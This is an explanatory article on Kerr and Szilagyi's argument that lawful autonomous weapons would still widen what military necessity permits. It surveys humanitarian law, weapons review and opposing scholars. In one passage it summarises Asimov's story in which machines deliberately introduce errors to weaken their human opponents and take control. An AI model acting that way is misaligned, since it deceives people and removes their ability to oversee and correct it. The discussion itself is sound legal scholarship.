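# Katie Szilagyi on killer robots, military necessity and the law of war

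## Who is Katie Szilagyi, and which rules of war does her argument concern?

Katie Szilagyi is a law professor at the University of Manitoba. She and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa argued that autonomous weapons would loosen the legal limits on war even if every weapon complied with the law. They reasoned that a new military capability expands what commanders consider necessary, and the law permits force partly on grounds of necessity.

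Szilagyi's argument concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to a war may fight it, regardless of who started it. Many opponents of "killer robots" predict that the machines will break that law. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that a robot could not tell a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter, because doing so requires understanding human intentions. Kerr and Szilagyi (2018), in *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies?*, argue that even a robot that complied with IHL, the engineers' own best case, would amplify destructive force.

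### An engineer among lawyers

Szilagyi took a degree in biosystems engineering at Manitoba in 2008 and then went to law school in Ottawa. In 2009, during her first year there, she began research for Kerr under a student scheme called "Technoship". When the University of Ottawa announced her later appointment at Manitoba, it said this work had introduced her early to subjects including online privacy, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence in the law. She received her JD, the Canadian professional law degree, in 2012 with specialisations in law and technology and in international law, according to the University of Manitoba, and her joint work with Kerr needed both.

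Before entering academia, Szilagyi clerked for two judges of Canada's Federal Court of Appeal, spent several years in commercial litigation at a large Toronto firm, and worked on life sciences governance for the Manitoba public service. She then earned a master's degree in law and technology from Tel Aviv University in 2017 and returned to Ottawa for doctoral study. She joined the University of Manitoba's law faculty in July 2021 and is now an associate professor, teaching property law, privacy law, and courses on technology and AI.

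Kerr, who died in 2019, was the senior partner. He joined Ottawa's law faculty in 2000 and held the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology from 2001. He also had appointments in medicine, philosophy and information studies. The University of Ottawa (2019) recalled in its obituary that he had campaigned for a worldwide ban on killer robots, speaking before governments at the United Nations, so one of the joint work's two authors had taken a side in the political dispute.

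### Two publications and a conference paper

The argument was first presented on 22 April 2012 in Miami, at the first We Robot conference, a meeting on robotics law and policy that Kerr had helped to launch. The programme, University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), lists "Asleep at the Switch?" on a panel about military robotics, with a subtitle that presents "lethal autonomous robots" as a force multiplier of military necessity. A force multiplier is anything that makes a military force more effective. Another speaker on the panel, Oren Gross, discussed criminal responsibility for international crimes that such robots commit. Szilagyi received her law degree that year, and Human Rights Watch did not publish its call for a ban until that November.

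Four years later the paper became a book chapter, and "killer robots" replaced "lethal autonomous robots" in the title. *Asleep at the Switch?* (Kerr and Szilagyi, 2016) surveys the state of robotic warfare and the advantages it offers an army, then discusses its effects on humanitarian law. It is one of two chapters in the part on war in *Robot Law* (Edward Elgar), a collection Kerr edited with Ryan Calo and Michael Froomkin.

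The companion article appeared in a symposium on science fiction and international law in the journal *Law, Culture and the Humanities*. Its title seems to play on Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict". The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who also borrowed from that story for a title, defined "evitable" as capable of being avoided. The word fits Kerr and Szilagyi's argument that the adoption of these weapons is not inevitable.

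The article most likely dates from 2013 and appeared online by 2014, although the print issue is dated February 2018 and most citations give that year. Kerr dated it to 2014 in *Journal Articles*, a list on his website. Its DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher assigns, has the digits 13 directly after the journal's serial number, where this publisher usually puts the year. The published version is probably also older than the chapter it appears to follow. On SSRN, a repository of scholarly papers, the listing for Kerr and Szilagyi has "Robotic Welfare" in the title, a misprint for "Warfare".

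### Which weapons are autonomous

An autonomous weapon, or killer robot, is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Kerr and Szilagyi also use the term "lethal autonomous robot". The autonomy that matters is over targeting. An essay in E-International Relations points out that a machine may steer itself through difficult terrain and still have no autonomy over lethal force, if a person decides whether to use it.

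That sets autonomous weapons apart from the armed drones of the past two decades. A Predator or Reaper has no crew on board, but a pilot, often on the other side of the world, decides whether to fire. Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by the human's place in this chain of decision, which military writers call "the loop". A weapon with a human *in* the loop attacks only on a person's command. With a human *on* the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it selects and attacks them without any human input.

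In theory, software that only recommends targets belongs in the same category as drones. Suppose a program searches hours of aerial footage and lists buildings that may hold weapons. If an officer then examines each building and decides whether to order a strike, a human has selected the target. The program has changed what the officer looks at, and perhaps how many strikes the officer can order in a day, but it has not attacked anything.

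In practice, human control over a weapon can be very limited. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide almost at once whether to fire. The military analyst Peter Singer said that operators of a comparable American system have half a second to override it, and that few would challenge what they take to be its better judgement. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Because of such cases, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that it hardly existed. The technical step to full autonomy can also be small. The sentry robots that South Korea installed along its border with the North in 2010 needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that they also had an automatic mode.

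Definitions also differ on whether the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which first went to sea in 1980, is autonomous. It can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself. Human Rights Watch classed it as "automatic" rather than autonomous because it follows a set sequence in a structured setting, while an autonomous robot must cope with an open one. A definition based only on who or what selects and attacks targets would include the Phalanx. The disagreement matters little to Kerr and Szilagyi's argument, which concerns machines that kill people in what they call complicated and context-dependent situations. A ship's gun firing at missiles over open water is a very different case.

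In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. But in May 2025 Jönsson (2025), introducing an interview with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, described the systems then in use as early, though potent, prototypes. People still controlled most combat robots remotely, but Jönsson expected more and more of them to fight and kill on their own in the near future.

### Distinction and proportionality

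Much of the modern law on attacks is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Many of its central rules still bind states that have not ratified it, because they are also customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.

Distinction is the rule that a party may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times, and civilian objects from military ones, and to "direct their operations only against military objectives". Kerr and Szilagyi call this principle "discrimination", an older name for it. An artillery officer may shell an enemy battery but not the market in the next village, even if shelling the market might frighten the enemy's government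 into talks. The rule is harder to apply when people change category. A farmer who picks up a rifle and joins a firefight loses protection from attack while he takes part, and regains it afterwards.

Distinction allows an army to attack a lawful target even if it knows the blast will probably hurt bystanders, but the attack must also be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries or property damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats the test as a duty of precaution. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the harm looks likely to be excessive. In their study of customary humanitarian law for the International Committee of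 the Red Cross (ICRC), Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found that the proportionality rule binds states as custom in both civil wars and wars between states.

A sniper on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target. If the building is empty, a commander may well be entitled to destroy it. If forty families are sheltering inside, destroying it to remove one sniper would almost certainly be excessive, and the commander must find another way or wait. According to a report by the ICRC, an attack is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm.

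This test judges an attack by what the attacker expected, not by what happened, and it provides no scale for deciding when civilian harm is "excessive". The military lawyer Wright described a training course for US Army lawyers in April 2007 at which he asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what the word means. The panel included a legal planner from the Israeli military, a legal adviser from the ICRC and an American scholar. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" down to damage that was simply unreasonable, a difference that could decide whether a strike goes ahead. Because the test weighs civilian harm against military advantage, a commander who comes to see more advantage in an attack can accept more civilian harm without any change in the wording of the rule.

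### Military necessity

The third principle, military necessity, appears in Kerr and Szilagyi's titles and is the hardest to define. It permits only the force that an army needs for a legitimate military purpose and that IHL does not otherwise forbid. Its classic statement is older than the Geneva Conventions. On 24 April 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union government issued its armies instructions drafted by the jurist Francis Lieber. Article 14 of these instructions, known as the *Lieber Code*, defines military necessity as the necessity of measures that are "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and also "lawful according to the modern law and usages of war".

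A measure must pass both tests. Suppose an enemy army draws its supplies across a bridge. Blowing up the bridge would cut off the supplies, so necessity allows an act of destruction that would be a crime in peacetime. If the enemy has already surrendered, blowing up the same bridge serves no military end, and necessity rules it out.

The rest of the *Lieber Code* shows how much the principle can permit and forbid. Article 15 permits armies to kill armed enemies, to cause other deaths where these are "incidentally unavoidable", to destroy property, and to cut off roads and food supplies. Article 16 forbids cruelty, torture to extract confessions, poison and the wanton devastation of a district. Article 38 makes necessity a condition, allowing soldiers to seize private property only on that ground. In article 19, necessity relaxes a rule instead. Commanders are to warn a town before they bombard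 it, so that women and children can leave, but they break no law by staying silent, since "surprise may be a necessity".

Lawyers have since narrowed the permission. A commander today cannot plead necessity to excuse breaking a rule of IHL unless the rule itself makes an exception for it. American military tribunals at Nuremberg rejected an old German doctrine that the needs of war could override its laws. The law also prohibits more than it once did. Article 17 of the *Lieber Code* allowed starving the enemy, "armed or unarmed", if that brought a quicker surrender, whereas article 54 of Additional Protocol I forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes necessity as subject to a principle of humanity, which excludes suffering that serves no military purpose.

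All of this tightening concerns Lieber's second test, whether a measure is lawful. Kerr and Szilagyi's argument is about the first test, whether a measure is indispensable, which still rests largely on soldiers' judgement of what their war requires and what means they have.

### Weapons review

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, breach the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds the state. For instance, a government that wants an autonomous sentry gun for its border would have to find out whether the gun's sensors can tell a soldier with a rifle from a shepherd with a stick. If they can do so in open desert but not in a town, the government could not lawfully use the gun in towns.

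States carry out these reviews themselves, and the Protocol neither sets up an outside inspector nor requires governments to publish their findings. Human Rights Watch wanted states to start reviewing at the earliest stage of development and continue through every production decision, because changing a design late costs far more. But even a thorough review compares the weapon with the rules as they stand. Article 36 does not require reviewers to estimate whether having the weapon will change how commanders later apply those rules, which is the effect Kerr and Szilagyi had in mind.

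## How could a new weapon change what counts as necessary?

What an army needs depends partly on what it can do, and Kerr and Szilagyi base their argument about military necessity on this. They wrote *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies?* in response to projects that try to build military robots able to comply with international humanitarian law.

### The argument in six steps

Put in order, the argument of the two joint works runs as follows:

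1. IHL claims to be technologically neutral. An attack must satisfy distinction, proportionality and military necessity, whatever weapon an army uses to carry it out.
2. Technologies carry built-in values, and a neutral approach overlooks them.
3. A disruptive technology changes what is possible. An army with autonomous weapons can make attacks that were once beyond its reach or too costly.
4. What is possible comes to seem necessary. Kerr and Szilagyi call this effect "normative pull".
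5. Commanders who see more attacks as necessary also see more military advantage in them, which tips the proportionality test towards attacking.
6. IHL therefore permits more destructive force than it did before the army had the weapons.

Kerr and Szilagyi apply the military term "force multiplier" to legal judgements about necessity. They argue that autonomous weapons increase the amount of force that military necessity appears to justify.

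Kerr and Szilagyi intend their conclusion to hold "even if lethal autonomous robots comport with IHL". They assume, for the sake of argument, that the robots attack only lawful targets and that every attack passes the proportionality test. Better engineering therefore doesn't answer their argument. More accurate sensors might partly address Human Rights Watch's objection, but they would also make the weapon more useful, which would give commanders more reason to attack.

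### Why the same rule can have a different effect

Technological neutrality means applying the same legal rules whatever technology people use, on the assumption that the technology does not itself change the rules' effect. The International Court of Justice took this approach in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which found that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones. The approach is attractive because existing rules can cover new weapons without a new treaty. The diplomats who drafted Additional Protocol I in the 1970s could not have foreseen the Reaper drone, but Reaper operators still may not attack civilians.

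In *Asleep at the Switch?*, Kerr and Szilagyi reply that neutrality "is not a safe presumption". One reason is that a rule's effect can depend on how hard something is to do, even if the rule does not mention difficulty. Kerr had raised a similar problem about policing in a May 2008 editorial, just after Canada's Supreme Court ruled on police searches with sniffer dogs. He predicted that electronic noses and sensor networks would soon supplement the dogs, and warned that if courts held these machines to the same standards, the state would be engaging in "an elongated stare". A dog and its handler can check only so many bags in a day, but sensors in a railway station could check every passenger, which would remove a practical limit on searches without any change in the law.

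Practical limits restrain armies alongside the law. Pilots get tired, analysts can study only so much footage, and a government may hesitate to risk soldiers' lives for a minor target. Autonomous weapons would weaken some of these limits.

Kerr and Szilagyi also claim that technologies themselves have an "embedded ideology". Suppose a company designs an autonomous sentry gun and must decide how confident the software has to be that a figure is an armed soldier before it fires. At 90 per cent, the gun will fail to fire on fewer attackers than at 99 per cent, but it will shoot more civilians. Whoever picks the number has judged whose lives to put at risk, and an army that buys the gun adopts that judgement.

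The rest of the argument does not depend on this claim. Cheap sensors lead to more searches because they are cheap, whatever values their designers held. A reader who thinks tools are neutral can still accept that a new tool may change what people do under an old rule.

### From possible to necessary

"Normative" here refers to norms, the standards by which people judge what they may or ought to do. Night fighting is a simple example of the pull. An army without night-vision equipment mostly stops at dusk, and nobody blames its commander for letting the enemy rest. With the equipment, it can attack at night. After a few commanders have done so successfully, one who waits until morning has to explain why she gave the enemy eight hours to dig in. Commanders are now expected to attack at night, though nobody decided to relax a legal standard.

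Kerr and Szilagyi write about what people can perceive as necessary. A perception can be wrong, but the proportionality rule also depends on what the people who planned an attack expected. A court could still reject a commander's judgement as unreasonable, but it would probably look at what other competent commanders do. If nearly all of them had come to rely on the new weapon, their practice would support her judgement.

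New capabilities can also narrow what is necessary. A commander who has only a large bomb can remove the sniper on the apartment block roof only by destroying the building. She no longer needs the bomb if she has a small armed robot that can climb the stairs. A less harmful option can thus rule out a more harmful one, under both military necessity and the precautions in Article 57. Kerr and Szilagyi's argument therefore requires both that capability affects necessity and that the attacks that come to seem necessary outweigh those that stop being necessary.

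Kerr and Szilagyi's step from necessity to proportionality is also open to question. They predict that the robots will skew "the proportionality metric", but necessity and proportionality are separate tests, and a mortar does not become more dangerous because an army can now reach it. The prediction could still come true if a commander who had come to regard destroying every enemy mortar as necessary placed a higher value on destroying each one, and so accepted more civilian deaths.

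In some cases, robots might even reduce the military advantage that a commander can claim. Australia counts the safety of its own forces as part of that advantage, so a commander might argue that bombing a building spares the infantry who would otherwise have to storm it. If robots could storm it instead, that argument would no longer be convincing.

### Fewer deaths per strike, more deaths in total

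Lawful attacks could add up to greater harm, as a hypothetical example (not from Kerr and Szilagyi) shows. Suppose an army carries out 10 strikes in a month and expects each to kill 20 civilians, or 200 in all. It then acquires much more precise autonomous weapons and expects each strike to kill 5 civilians. But the weapons are also cheap and need no crews, so the army can now carry out 60 strikes a month. If commanders order all 60, they should expect to kill 300 civilians.

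Each of the 60 strikes may be lawful. The proportionality rule applies to individual attacks, and Additional Protocol I doesn't limit the total number of civilians an army may kill over a month or a war. If the original ten targets were important enough to justify 20 deaths each, they also justify 5. The fifty new targets are probably less important, but the law may now permit attacks on them too. Killing 5 civilians to destroy a single mortar might not be excessive, even though killing 20 might well be. Greater precision can therefore make such an attack lawful even if commanders value the mortar no more than before.

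The expected total does not have to rise. At 5 deaths per strike, the army would need more than 40 strikes, over four times as many as before, to exceed the old figure of 200. If it tripled its strikes to 30, expected deaths would fall to 150. More generally, if a weapon divides the expected deaths per strike by *k*, the total rises only if the number of strikes grows by a factor greater than *k*.

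Normative pull could affect both the number of strikes and the number of deaths in each. Commanders have to want the additional strikes, and they may also come to accept more harm in each one. If they accepted 8 deaths per strike instead of 5, the total would reach 200 after 25 strikes, and 60 strikes would kill 480 people.

The claim that civilians would suffer more overall therefore depends on an assumption about how commanders would behave. They might run out of worthwhile targets long before the number of strikes quadrupled. The new strikes might replace artillery fire that would have killed more people, or they might shorten the war. To test the assumption, a researcher would need figures for strikes and casualties before and after an army adopted such weapons, and an estimate of what would have happened without them.

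Kerr and Szilagyi's conclusion is about how much destructive force IHL permits, and a rise in permitted force is easier to establish than a rise in deaths. An army that makes 30 precise strikes instead of 10 crude ones may use more force while killing fewer civilians. A defender of the weapons could accept that IHL had allowed more attacks and still consider the result an improvement.

### The warning in "Asleep at the Switch?"

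In *Asleep at the Switch?*, Kerr and Szilagyi survey the weapons' military advantages. This matters to their argument because hardly anyone would be drawn to a weapon that gave an army no advantage.

Kerr and Szilagyi's chapter also contains a more familiar warning, that "serious and catastrophic consequences become foreseeable" when robots have full autonomy to pull the trigger in complicated situations that depend on context. Engineers could in principle answer this warning about poor performance by building a better robot, but that would not answer the argument about necessity.

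At the end of the chapter, Kerr and Szilagyi fear that those with the power to introduce these weapons have not fully come to terms with the implications. The phrase "asleep at the switch" suits this concern because it means neglecting a job on which other people's safety depends. It comes from the railways, where a worker who failed to set a switch could send a train down the wrong track.

In a 2016 review of the Edward Elgar collection, the Portuguese lawyer Nuno Sousa e Silva reported that Kerr and Szilagyi saw a pressing need for an international agreement but had no strong opinion on how to tackle the problems they had identified. Peter Asaro, who wrote the next chapter, argued more specifically for laws that would pre-empt autonomous weapons. He relied on customary law and on the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity"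 where no treaty covers their situation.

Kerr and Szilagyi expect normative pull even among armies that comply with international humanitarian law, so an agreement that merely told armies to follow that law when using autonomous weapons would do little about it. Their reasoning favours an agreement that restricts which autonomous weapons armies may have, or what they may do with them, beyond what the general rules already require.

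### Asimov and the inevitable Machines

*Evitable Conflicts* challenges the belief that autonomous weapons will arrive whatever anyone decides. Its title closely matches wording at the end of Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", first published in 1950. In it, the world's economy is managed by the Machines, four giant computers whose design forbids them to harm people. The world's leading politician, Stephen Byerley, consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin when small errors appear in the Machines' results. She concludes that they are making the errors deliberately to reduce the influence of people who oppose them, because they have calculated that humanity would suffer without their management.

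Calvin tells Byerley that humanity has lost any say in its own future, and that this may be for the best. She says that all conflicts are now evitable and only the Machines are inevitable. Kerr and Szilagyi's title keeps both halves of that remark but adds a question mark after "Inevitable Technologies".

In Asimov's story, people lose control even though the Machines do not rebel and still follow the rule against harming people, as they have come to interpret it. Kerr and Szilagyi likewise imagine robots that follow the rules of war while the limits on war loosen.

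Kerr and Szilagyi reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that society can only adapt. The term is used in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Kerr and Szilagyi contend that IHL, despite its claim to neutrality, permits deterministic thinking. A lawyer who applies the general rules to a new weapon usually assumes that the army has the weapon and considers how soldiers may use it. A weapons review under Article 36 happens earlier, but it also takes the existing rules as given.

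Normative pull can itself sound deterministic, since it implies that an army with the weapon will come to regard using it as necessary. Kerr and Szilagyi can still hold that governments are free to refuse the weapon, because in their account necessity expands only after adoption. But if governments can refuse a weapon, perhaps they can also resist its pull after adopting it, for instance by limiting the number of strikes a commander may order in a day. The case for not adopting the weapons at all depends on how well such limits would hold.

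### Kerr's appeal to Canada

Kerr (2014) gave a short version of the argument in *Keep Killer Robots Fictional*, an editorial published in the *Ottawa Citizen* on 27 April 2014. Kerr's archived website dates its copy to that day but gives 26 April 2016 as the original publication date. The 2016 date must be a mistake, because the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach in Ottawa, Canada* (2014) and a notice from the University of Ottawa (2014) both give the 2014 date, and Kerr wrote of campaign events due to begin that Monday, 28 April.

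Kerr wrote that supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to outperform human soldiers ethically as well as physically. A robot does not get exhausted or avenge a dead comrade, and programmers could write the rules of war into its software. Kerr traced this hope to Aristotle, who imagined automata that would make slaves unnecessary, and to Asimov, whose fictional engineers programmed robots to obey so that the public would trust them. He feared "the voluntary relinquishment of human control to machines" and the dependence that would follow, not a robot uprising.

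Kerr then argued that to comply with IHL, a robot would have to tell combatants from non-combatants in the middle of a fight, assess whether force was proportionate in every possible conflict, and understand military operations well enough to decide whether force was necessary. He judged these abilities far beyond the robots of 2014 and of the foreseeable future. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but Kerr's argument did not depend on that forecast.

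Kerr also argued that robots would be a bad idea even if they could comply. He objected that leaving life-or-death decisions to them crosses a fundamental moral line, and that governments would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of people. He then added the argument he shared with Szilagyi, that the weapons would be "a force multiplier of perceived military needs" and would skew proportionality. The three objections are independent. The moral one would apply even if robots reduced the number of deaths. The second concerns the decision to go to war, which IHL does not govern, whereas normative pull affects how armies fight once a war has begun.

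Kerr asked the Canadian government, "at a minimum", to do four things:

- create a national moratorium on the use of killer robots;
- commit itself to obeying IHL and human rights law in all its activities involving robot weapons, and to strengthening that law if necessary;
- be as open as possible about its weapons reviews, including the measures it uses to test robots;
- take part in international debate and exchange best practices with other states.

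Of these, the moratorium responds most directly to the argument about necessity. Open reviews and a promise to obey the law would help ensure that robots complied with IHL, but Kerr expected the weapons to increase destructive force even if they complied. A moratorium would prevent commanders from having the weapons, but only in Canada, and commanders elsewhere would still be tempted to use them.

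The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose Ottawa events featured Kerr and Asaro, wanted new international law to ban the weapons before anyone deployed them. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the campaign, cited Canada's leadership on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That treaty is an exception to technological neutrality because it prohibits a kind of weapon no matter how carefully an army uses it.

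In July 2015, again in the *Ottawa Citizen*, Kerr explained why he had signed an open letter from AI and robotics researchers seeking a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He warned of a global AI arms race and repeated that delegating decisions about life and death crosses a moral line. He argued that effectiveness alone could never justify playing Russian roulette with other people's lives.

That November, in remarks that the University of Ottawa (2015) published, Kerr described the autonomous weapons then in development as "unpredictable by design". He said their decisions would draw on so many inputs and such complex algorithms that perhaps no human could fully understand or predict them. A government could hardly show in a weapons review that such a machine would obey IHL. Kerr therefore assumed a fully compliant robot only for the sake of argument.

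## Can existing humanitarian law cope with autonomous weapons?

Defenders of the existing law often begin with the failings of human soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has done research for the US Army, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots could reduce atrocities and war crimes. A 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on troops in Iraq partly motivated his work. According to Nathan Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020), the report found that 4 per cent of soldiers and 7 per cent of marines admitted to harming non-combatants unnecessarily. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Troops with high levels of anger, an emotion robots do not have, were twice as likely to behave unethically.

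Arkin also warns that governments might go to war more readily, the technology might fall into the wrong hands, and missions might expand beyond their original aims, which is close to Kerr and Szilagyi's concern.

### The legal case

Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) replied to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. Schmitt complained that its report confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it, whereas biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. Unless a treaty specifically bans it, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it causes unnecessary suffering, if nobody can aim it at a specific military target, or if its effects are uncontrollable. Autonomy alone causes none of these problems. Schmitt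 argues that even a robot that could not tell a soldier from a civilian might be lawful, because an army could send it against tanks in a remote desert.

If an autonomous weapon were used among civilians, the rules on how armies use weapons would apply. Schmitt concedes that software would struggle to judge military advantage, which changes during a battle, so he proposes that people judge it beforehand. An operator could set a conservative limit on the civilian harm acceptable for destroying one tank. The software could then raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks, or adjust it according to whether the tank was heading for the front. Anyone who sent a robot into a situation where it was likely to cause excessive harm would be breaking the law. Schmitt concludes that the existing restrictions are "sufficiently robust to safeguard humanitarian values".

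Ten years later, Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenged objections based on machines not being human. He argues that critics compare robots with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper, and that decades of psychological research show no such soldier exists. He thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than people ever will. Some critics say that only a moral being may decide to kill. Heller answers that a robot only carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so the decision to kill is still made by a human.

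Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, doubt that writing such rules is the same as deciding in the moment to take a life. They point out that Heller himself accepts that nobody can know in advance every target an autonomous weapon will attack.

Kerr and Szilagyi's argument does not depend on most of this dispute. They grant that autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, so they need not contest Arkin's forecast or Schmitt's view that the weapons are lawful in themselves. Their argument also does not rely on what machines lack, which is Heller's subject. Heller's criticism does apply to Kerr's separate objection that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines crosses a moral line. A reader persuaded by Heller could still accept the joint argument without that objection.

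They do dispute that the law is adequate just because autonomous weapons can comply with it. Schmitt's ceiling on civilian harm shows why this matters. Somebody has to set the ceiling, based on what destroying a tank seems to be worth. If officers come to expect to destroy every tank they can find, that value may rise, and the software will apply the higher ceiling in every machine at once. A weapons review would probably miss the change. Schmitt himself says that reviewers generally should not consider proportionality, because it depends on the circumstances of each attack.

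### Necessity is also a limit

Kerr and Szilagyi argue that necessity can expand, increasing the force the law permits. A military lawyer might object that necessity exists to restrain force. Wood argues that allowing any harm that brings some military advantage would amount to *Kriegsraison*, the German doctrine rejected at Nuremberg. Schmitt argues that necessity has "no independent valence" in judging these weapons, because a target must already offer some military advantage before anyone may attack it, and the proportionality rule already forbids harming civilians for no advantage.

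Kerr and Szilagyi write about what people can *perceive* as necessary. A limit that depends on perceived need will shift when that perception changes, even if nobody revives *Kriegsraison*.

Schmitt's version of the objection needs a further reply, and the one given here is a reconstruction, not Kerr and Szilagyi's own. If necessity adds nothing to military advantage, they could restate their claim in terms of advantage and keep the same mechanism. An army gains nothing from targeting a mortar it cannot reach, but once it can reach the mortar, destroying it offers an advantage that a commander may weigh against civilian harm. The objection does limit how far the mechanism can go, however. Necessity cannot make civilians lawful targets or excuse excessive harm, so any expansion has to stay within the limits set by the other rules.

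### Better weapons may make the law stricter

Schmitt considers the duty to take precautions the key to the controversy, and faults Human Rights Watch for not examining it. An attacker must choose the means likely to cause the least civilian harm without sacrificing military advantage. If a human-controlled weapon would achieve the same objective with less harm, and without significant risk to its operator, using the robot would be illegal. If the robot would cause less harm, a ban would hurt civilians, because the army could lawfully use the more harmful weapon instead.

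Schmitt is right about a single strike, but a reply on behalf of Kerr and Szilagyi would start from their claim about how much force the law permits in an operation. The duty mostly governs how a commander carries out an attack he already wants to make. When two targets offer a similar advantage, it also requires him to choose the one he can attack with less danger to civilians. But like proportionality, it sets no limit on the total harm from many modest strikes.

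Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a munition to keep civilian harm low, and the hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, called "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example, solving the easy problem might mean that a strike near a school with 200 children kills fifty of them instead of all of them.

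The duty could even add to normative pull. If an army's robot is the least harmful way to destroy a target, a commander who has decided to attack may be legally required to use it. The duty also depends on what is feasible, a standard that Schmitt admits is fairly elastic. In one of his examples, a commander need not send a drone ahead to locate the enemy more precisely if the drone would be more useful elsewhere. An army that carried out six times as many strikes would probably have fewer drones to spare for each.

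### Aircraft and guided bombs did the same

Aircraft let armies attack targets far behind the front, and guided bombs let them attack in places where they might once have held back. If new capabilities expand what counts as military necessity, autonomous weapons may be just another example.

Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they will make it easier for democracies to go to war. He thinks critics understate this objection, because weapons that spare civilians as well as soldiers make governments even more willing to fight. But most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect, so he regards it as an objection to modern warfare itself.

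Kerr and Szilagyi state their premise about disruptive technologies in general, so they can accept the comparison. If aircraft also loosened the limits on force, that precedent is not reassuring. Schwarz and Renic reply to Heller similarly, arguing that autonomous weapons reproduce old problems and in many cases intensify them. They add that the drafters of IHL had human capacities and limitations in mind. Kerr and Szilagyi could build on that by arguing that a guided bomb still needs people to choose its target and usually a crew to deliver it, while an autonomous weapon can operate without either. This extension is again a reconstruction.

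The history of air war also counts against Kerr and Szilagyi's argument. After the bombing of cities in the Second World War, states agreed in Additional Protocol I to forbid treating several separate military targets in a city as one large target. The rules became stricter even though the capacity to bomb had grown enormously, but the change took more than thirty years. Kerr and Szilagyi therefore need to show that autonomous weapons differ enough from guided bombs to justify refusing them while keeping guided bombs. Their general premise cannot show this because it applies to both kinds of weapon.

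### The law already bans some weapons

The treaty on anti-personnel mines is one of several exceptions to technological neutrality. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons, bans blinding lasers, and other treaties ban cluster munitions and biological weapons.

Kerr and Szilagyi can also answer part of this objection from their own wording, because they criticise neutrality as an "approach to regulation", and an approach can have exceptions. They could even cite the bans in their favour, since states gave up neutrality where they judged the general rules too weak.

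States banned blinding lasers because of what they do to their victims, and mines and cluster munitions largely because they kill civilians indiscriminately, often years after a war. These reasons resemble Schmitt's tests for a weapon that is unlawful in itself, and a robot that complied with IHL would not be unlawful under them. To ban such a robot on Kerr and Szilagyi's grounds, states would have to accept a different kind of reason, namely that armies would use a lawful weapon too much.

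### Wood's opposite conclusion from necessity

Wood also accepts all the engineers' promises, but he concludes that better robots need less force. If a robot could aim better than any soldier, process information faster, and move in close because no one would die if it were destroyed, it would seldom need to kill. Armies usually win by inflicting casualties, and in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, so "a bullet through the knee" would be enough.

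Article 35 of Additional Protocol I forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, treats disabling enemy soldiers as enough for victory. Wood concludes that designing an autonomous weapon to kill would probably be illegal. In the rare cases where killing was necessary, the robot could request human permission, but it would then no longer be fully autonomous.

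Wood concedes that necessity would not count against lethal robots if they fought better than non-lethal ones, although a state would first have to show that they did. Some lawyers dispute his starting point, holding that soldiers may attack enemy combatants simply because they are combatants. Wood answers that an attack must still serve a military purpose, and that his argument concerns the design of weapons, not the conduct of soldiers.

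The two accounts of necessity are compatible. Wood considers how much a robot needs to harm the soldier in front of it, while Kerr and Szilagyi consider how much force an army will think it needs overall. An army could follow Wood's advice to wound instead of kill and still make far more attacks. Wood notes that a Hellfire missile cost about $117,000, while a rifle round costs cents, so an army could deploy more small drones if they carried light arms. He counts this in favour of lightly armed drones, but it is also how an army would begin to think it needs more force, which is the problem Kerr and Szilagyi describe.

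### Sharkey's case for a ban

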